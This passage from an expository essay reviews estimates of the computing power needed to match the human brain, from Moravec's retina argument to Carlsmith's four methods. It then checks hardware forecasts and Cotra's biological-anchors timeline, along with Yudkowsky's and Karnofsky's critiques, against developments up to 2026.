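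This hardly tests the estimate, because nobody had measured what share of a brain's power goes into playing chess. An estimate of 10^13 would have given a share of about 1/3 by the same reasoning, and 10^15 would have given 1/300. Deep Blue also shows only that 3 million MIPS was enough for chess at that level, not that it was necessary. In *What is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), John McCarthy argues that chess programs use huge amounts of computation to make up for mechanisms that people have and programmers do not yet understand.

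### Is the retina typical?

In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), Anders Sandberg, later a co-author of *Whole Brain Emulation*, objected that the retina may be a poor sample of the brain. He pointed out that it is highly optimised and very regular, and has to be flat to do its job, whereas the cortex is a dense three-dimensional network that might do much more computing. Moravec agreed that the retina is untypical and said he would use another structure if he knew of a convincing computer equivalent. He thought his figure could be too high, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into other tissue. But he thought it could also be too low, since evolution may have found better designs for the rest of the brain, which doesn't have to be transparent.

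Sandberg also wanted to scale by the number of neurons. He estimated that the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina and said that Moravec's estimate might therefore be one or two orders of magnitude too small. But those ratios give a lower result, 10^12 to 10^13, so Moravec's estimate would be too large.

Moravec used an argument from evolution to defend comparing neural tissue by volume rather than by number of neurons. Two small neurons use about as much of the body's resources as one that is twice as large, so natural selection should favour the most computing per unit of volume, not per cell. One neuron with 10,000 synapses might do the work of 50 neurons with 50 synapses each. This is a good reason not to count all neurons as equal, but it doesn't show that every part of the brain evolved to do the same amount of computing per unit of volume.

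Sandberg made his own component count, grouping the neurons of the cortex into about 10^8 columns joined by 10^14 links. If each link carries 100 pulses a second and each pulse takes one instruction to process, matching the brain takes 10^16 instructions per second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec replied that counting switching events is a poor way to measure computing, because the amount of switching needed for the same result varies greatly with how the parts are arranged. This is a strong argument for the retina method, but the objection applies equally to Moravec's own estimate from the 1970s.

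Another commentator, Paul Hughes, suggested that structures inside neurons called microtubules might also compute, which would raise the estimate at least a hundredfold. Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational neuroscientist, answered that there was no evidence for this. Moravec replied that his method includes every mechanism in the retina, known or unknown, because it starts from the retina's output, "unless the retina provides results no one yet suspects". If the retina does much more than detect edges and motion, then 100 instructions per detection is too few, and the estimate for the whole brain rises in proportion.

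### When the hardware would arrive

Moravec combined each estimate with the falling price of computers to forecast when the hardware would be available.

| Year of forecast | Operations per second | When and at what price |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | 10^12 | in about ten years, for a million dollars |
| 1978 | 10^12 | by the 21st century, for $10 million |
| 1988 | 10^13 | before 2010 for $10 million; by 2030 for $1,000 |
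| 1998 | 10^14 | in the 2020s, for about $1,000 |

In his 1976 forecast, Moravec assumed that computing would become a hundred times cheaper in five years and ten times cheaper again in the next five. Between 1988 and 1998 he raised his estimate of the computing power required tenfold, but his date for a cheap machine hardly moved because prices had begun to fall faster. He chose $1,000 as the price because he expected machines with human abilities to make economic sense only once they cost less than people. The supercomputers of 1998 could already do a few million MIPS, but he thought their owners would keep them for scientific problems that nothing else could solve.

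These dates mattered to Moravec because he believed that computing power determines how fast AI advances. He argued that from 1960 to 1990 AI programs had only about 1 MIPS to run on, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. Once researchers' machines began to improve, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, programs began to read text and recognise speech, and robots drove across country.

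The economist Robin Hanson objected that these successes came from fields known to be limited by speed. Many researchers had avoided those fields and chosen problems they thought were limited by knowledge. He also asked whether, on Moravec's theory, it would be best to dismiss most researchers and spend their salaries on supercomputers for the rest. Moravec replied with an example in which 1,000 researchers reach human-level AI in 20 years. Ten researchers with the same total budget would have enough computing power in 14 years, but he thought they could not do enough trial and error in that time. Moravec therefore treated computing power as the main limit under the conditions of 1998, but not as the only thing AI needs.

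### McCarthy's objection

John McCarthy, Moravec's adviser at Stanford and a founder of AI, had rejected the argument from the beginning. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he doubted that existing ideas would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times more computing power. He thought the computers of 1976 could reach human-level intelligence, and perhaps human-level vision, if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the quickest route might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

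McCarthy also used Moravec's own numbers to argue that speed was not the only obstacle. At 160 seconds each, a thousand visual operations would take a PDP-10 160,000 seconds, or nearly two days, to process one picture fully. A newer model could do it in about nine hours. If speed were the only obstacle, researchers should already have been able to demonstrate a program that saw as well as a person, but very slowly. Moravec had written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known, which McCarthy called "simply false".

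McCarthy was right that nobody had such a program. But Moravec rightly replied in the later version of his essay that slow computers also make it hard to find the right program. He often had to process tens of images, which took hours, to see whether a change had helped. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so testing them would have taken days or weeks.

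The two men never settled the matter. In 2007 McCarthy still believed the computers of thirty years earlier were fast enough "if only we knew how to program them". Moravec had conceded in *Ripples and Puddles* that a sufficiently abstract program might produce humanlike intelligence on existing machines, but he thought writing it might take geniuses lifetimes of work, or be beyond human ability.

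## What did later estimates find, and did the hardware arrive on time?

The best-known estimates since Moravec's *Mind Children* put the speed needed to match a brain between 10^13 and 10^22 operations per second. They differ mostly because researchers disagree about how much of the brain's detail a computer has to reproduce. By 2025 a graphics card costing about $1,000 came close to 10^14, as Moravec had forecast, but Kurzweil's forecast of 10^16 for the same price had not come true on time. Neither forecast included the computing needed to train an AI system, which is far more than is needed to run one.

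### Energy, synapses and levels of detail

Merkle (1989), in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, started from the brain's power supply. A pulse travels along an insulated axon by jumping between gaps in the insulation, about a millimetre apart. Each jump discharges a stretch of membrane, which acts as a small capacitor, and the cell has to recharge it. Merkle put the capacitance at 9 × 10^-13 farads and the voltage at 0.11 volts:

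- ½ × 9 × 10^-13 farads × (0.11 volts)² = 5 × 10^-15 joules per jump
- 10 watts ÷ 5 × 10^-15 joules = 2 × 10^15 jumps per second

The brain uses about 25 watts, but Merkle assumed that only 10 go into computing. To convert jumps into synapse operations, he also needed the average distance between synapses. People recognise a picture in about 100 milliseconds, which leaves time for at most 100 synapses in a row. He guessed that the signal travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which gives one synapse per millimetre. This is the weakest step, because a path from the eye to the back of the brain may not be typical. Merkle also multiplied 10^15 synapses by 10 pulses a second to get 10^16 operations a second, and scaled up from the retina to get 10^12 to 10^14. He settled on a range of 10^13 to 10^16.

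Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, multiplied neurons, synapses, signals per second and bits per signal to get about 10^17. He meant this as an upper bound because large groups of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. This redundancy could make the true figure much lower. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimates that the brain's 10^14 connections, all computing at once, perform 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. According to *Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence* (2022), he later estimated that simulating every neuron would take 10^19, but thought 10^16 was enough to reproduce what each region of the brain does.

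Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, considered what it would take to scan a particular brain and run a working software copy of it. They expressed the required computing speed in floating-point operations (arithmetic steps on numbers with a movable decimal point) per second, or FLOP/s. Their estimate depends on whether the copy tracks groups of neurons, the pulses of each neuron, or the electrical state of each small compartment of a neuron.

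| Estimate | Main assumptions | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 10 watts; 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre | 10^13 to 10^16 |
| Kurzweil | 10^14 connections; 200 calculations a second each | 2 × 10^16 |
| Bostrom | 5 × 10^14 synapses; 100 signals a second; 5 bits each | 10^17 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, groups of neurons | 10^13 connections; 100 updates a second | 10^15 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, spiking neurons | 10^15 connections; 1,000 updates a second | 10^18 |
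| Sandberg and Bostrom, electrical detail | 10^15 compartments; 10,000 updates a second | 10^22 |

(At 10 operations per update, the inputs for spiking neurons actually multiply to 10^19.)

Bostrom's total is only five times Kurzweil's, although the two disagree about the number of synapses and how much each one does. Modeling electrical detail instead of pulses raises Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate 10,000-fold, and tracking individual molecules would raise it to 10^43. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) still does not specify the level of detail, defining an emulation as a model that matches a brain's internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail".

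### How much does one neuron compute?

The lower estimates treat a neuron as little more than a device that adds up its inputs. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London tested this by training artificial networks to imitate a detailed computer model of one cell from a rat's cortex, millisecond by millisecond. They needed networks with five to eight layers to match it. When they removed the model's NMDA receptors, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

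*The case for emulating insect brains* (2018) puts a fruit fly's brain at 10^9 FLOP/s, counting only the processing between cells. Including computation inside each neuron raises the estimate by a factor of 1.2 million, to 1.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The same factor would raise a human estimate of 10^16 to about 10^22, which is Sandberg and Bostrom's figure for electrical detail.

Bostrom had already given a reason to doubt such figures. A neuroscientist modeling a cell's chemistry and electricity can use any amount of computing on that one cell. But a machine that does the brain's work needs to reproduce only the features of the cell's response that affect the whole network, and he thought simple standard units would probably be enough. The same doubt applies to Beniaguev and his colleagues' result, because their networks had to reproduce timing that may be more precise than the brain uses.

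### Carlsmith's four methods

The most thorough estimate comes from Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy after conversations with more than 30 experts. Carlsmith used four methods to estimate how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software.

His mechanistic method, the one he relies on most, estimates the computing power needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to perform the same tasks. It gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s and assumes much lower firing rates than the older component counts. His colleague Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, cites his figures as 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, each receiving 0.1 to 2 pulses a second, whereas Bostrom had assumed 100. That comes to between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 pulses a second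 in total, so 10^17 FLOP/s allows about 50 operations per pulse at the highest rate.

The functional method scales up from a part of the brain that machines can already imitate, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because it is unclear how much computing it would take to fully replace the retina and how closely the retina resembles the rest of the brain. He treats estimates based on the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10^13 to 10^17 is not far too low.

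The limit method sets a ceiling using Landauer's principle, which gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. (This is the physicist Rolf Landauer, not the psychologist who measured memory.) At body temperature the minimum is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so a 20-watt brain could erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. Merkle's ceiling is far lower because a nerve pulse uses over a million times this minimum for every millimetre it travels. Carlsmith does not consider the limit method conclusive, but he thinks the true requirement is unlikely to exceed its bounds.

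The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. Carlsmith discusses it only briefly. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* applies it using traversed edges per second (TEPS), a measure of how quickly a computer can follow the links in a large network. It estimates the brain's performance at between 1.8 × 10^13 and 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS, up to ten times more than that of the supercomputers of the time.

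Carlsmith personally judges it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is required at under 10 per cent. His training is in philosophy, not neuroscience, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates. He also points out that it is easier to show that some amount of computing is enough than that it is necessary.

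His figures depend on the computer having enough memory and moving data fast enough to keep its processors busy. Bostrom had argued that speed would be the bottleneck, because a synapse stores perhaps one byte but carries 100 signals a second, while computers have the one-to-one ratio of memory to speed that Moravec had noticed. In practice, memory can run out first. When the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated a brain, he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of its synapses, so his program had to regenerate the brain's anatomy at every time step.

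Carlsmith also distinguishes the computation needed to run a system from the computation needed to train it. ResNet-152, a program that classifies images, needs about 10^10 operations to label a picture, but its training took about 10^19, a billion times as many.

### Did the hardware arrive?

In 1998 Moravec forecast that about $1,000 would buy 10^14 instructions per second in the 2020s. In 2020, by Carlsmith's figures, a data-centre chip with that speed cost about $10,000. In January 2025 NVIDIA began selling the GeForce RTX 5080, a graphics card for home computers, at $999. NVIDIA rates it at 5.6 × 10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers and about 9 × 10^14 with 4-bit numbers. With inflation, Moravec's $1,000 had become about $1,950 by then, close to the $1,999 launch price of the faster RTX 5090, which does 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. These prices exclude the rest of the computer,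 and a floating-point operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but his forecast was still very accurate.

Kurzweil's forecast was too optimistic. According to a timeline in Computerwoche, he expected $1,000 to buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2020. In 2025, the RTX 5080 graphics card was still about 180 times too slow with 32-bit numbers and about 11 times too slow with 4-bit numbers.

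| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Moravec, 1976: 10^12 in about ten years, for $1 million | Late: in 1997 the fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 |
| Moravec, 1978: 10^12 by the 21st century, for $10 million | Close: a 3 × 10^12 machine ordered in the late 1990s cost $94 million |
| Moravec, 1988: 10^13 by 2030, for $1,000 | Early: $999 bought 5.6 × 10^13 in 2025 |
| Moravec, 1998: 10^14 in the 2020s, for about $1,000 | On time, within a factor of two in 32 bits |
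| Bostrom: 10^17 between 2015 and 2024, in the fastest supercomputers | On time: 2 × 10^17 by 2018 |
| Kurzweil: 10^16 in 2020, for $1,000 | Late |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 10^18 for $1 million, in 2019 or 2042 | 2019 was too early: in 2020 about $1 billion bought 4 × 10^17 |

Sandberg and Bostrom gave two dates because they extrapolated two price trends, one for supercomputers and a slower one for ordinary computers.

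### Memory and speed of a current model

Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model, has 550 billion weights, which would take up 2.2 × 10^12 bits at 4 bits each and 8.8 × 10^12 at 16 bits. The smaller figure is about 2,000 times Landauer's estimate of what a person remembers and 60 times Zheng and Meister's upper limit. But it is about 1/200 of the storage that Bartol and colleagues' measurements imply for 10^14 synapses, and von Neumann's 2.8 × 10^20 bits would hold more than 100 million 4-bit copies of the model.

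Running such a model takes less computing power than most brain estimates would suggest. Nemotron 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses about a tenth of its weights for each token. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so the model needs about 10^11 operations per token, not counting the operations that relate it to earlier text. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people normally speak, it needs about 10^12 FLOP/s, a tenth of the lowest figure in Carlsmith's range.

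Training a language model takes far more computation. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the training of GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, at about 10^23 operations. It also cites data from the research group Epoch AI showing that training computation grew 3.6-fold a year. Six years of growth at that rate gives about 2 × 10^26 operations. A brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s would take nearly 7,000 years to perform that many, so an estimate of the brain's speed could not have predicted that amount.

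### Cotra's forecast

Cotra tried to predict the training requirement as well. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She took about 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain, based on Carlsmith's work, and raised it to 10^16 to allow for how sophisticated the artificial designs of 2020 seemed. From the ratio of computation to size in existing networks, she inferred that the system would have about 3 × 10^14 parameters, or weights. That is more than 500 times as many as Nemotron 3 Ultra has. Her formula for training was:

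- training operations = F × H × K P^α

F is the number of operations per second of the system's experience, and H is the number of seconds it takes to find out whether an action worked. K P^α is the number of trials needed, which grows with the number of parameters, P. Cotra was least sure about H, which she thought could be anything from a second to several years. Her median estimates with the methods of 2020 ran from 10^31 to 10^38 operations, depending on H.

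She combined these with other anchors, including the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022), this gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100.

By February 2026 Astral Codex Ten considered a date in the 2050s no longer plausible. AI systems could already do most tasks that take people seconds, were making progress on tasks that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a full day. By December the leading models often completed software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or longer.

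Cotra predicted the growth in spending and the fall in chip prices fairly well. Her main error was to underestimate progress in algorithms. She relied mostly on a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 program halved every 16 months, and assumed that progress would be slower. She forecast that better methods would reduce the computation needed for training by a factor of about 1.3 a year, while Epoch's estimate for leading models is 3. Combined with the growth in computing, Epoch's estimate means the effective computation in training runs grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, compared with the 3.6 she had expected. Over six years, the difference compounds to a factor of about 700.

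At Epoch's rate, matching the leading training runs of 2026 with 2020 methods would take about 1.5 × 10^29 operations. Less than two more years of growth would bring that figure to 10^31, but this is Cotra's median only for a system that can learn from feedback within seconds or minutes. In a 2025 review, John Crox put Epoch's numbers into Tom Davidson's later version of Cotra's model, which moved the forecast from 2043 to 2030.

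### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky (2021) argues in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that forecasters should not use the brain this way. The date of human-level AI depends on how much computing power is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can extrapolate only the first from a graph. He points out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive once engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he expects the same of computation.

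He also argues that a well-designed machine could match a brain with fewer operations. A chip can perform a billion sequential steps per second, while a neuron can perform perhaps 200, and fast serial hardware can imitate slow parallel hardware more easily than the reverse. Von Neumann had pointed out the same asymmetry.

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, argues that Cotra's method gives a soft upper bound. Once developers can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, he reasons, someone will probably have succeeded by that route or a cheaper one. He also defends Moravec's 1988 forecast, which he summarises as human-level AI between 2010 and 2020. He considers those dates impressive compared with the view of most people at the time, who thought such a machine was nowhere near.

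Karnofsky's argument defends an upper bound well, but Cotra offered her probabilities as "a rough central estimate". As a central estimate, 2052 now looks much too late, mainly because better methods reduce the computing power needed, as Yudkowsky stressed. But his comparison with energy goes too far. Since 2020 AI has improved largely because developers used more computing power, and the gains have been regular enough to measure. Yudkowsky also suspected that models of the GPT type would stop improving at about the level he expected of GPT-4, and that human-level AI would need a different approach. Astral Codex Ten found no such change of approach by February 2026, and the models have continued to improve since.
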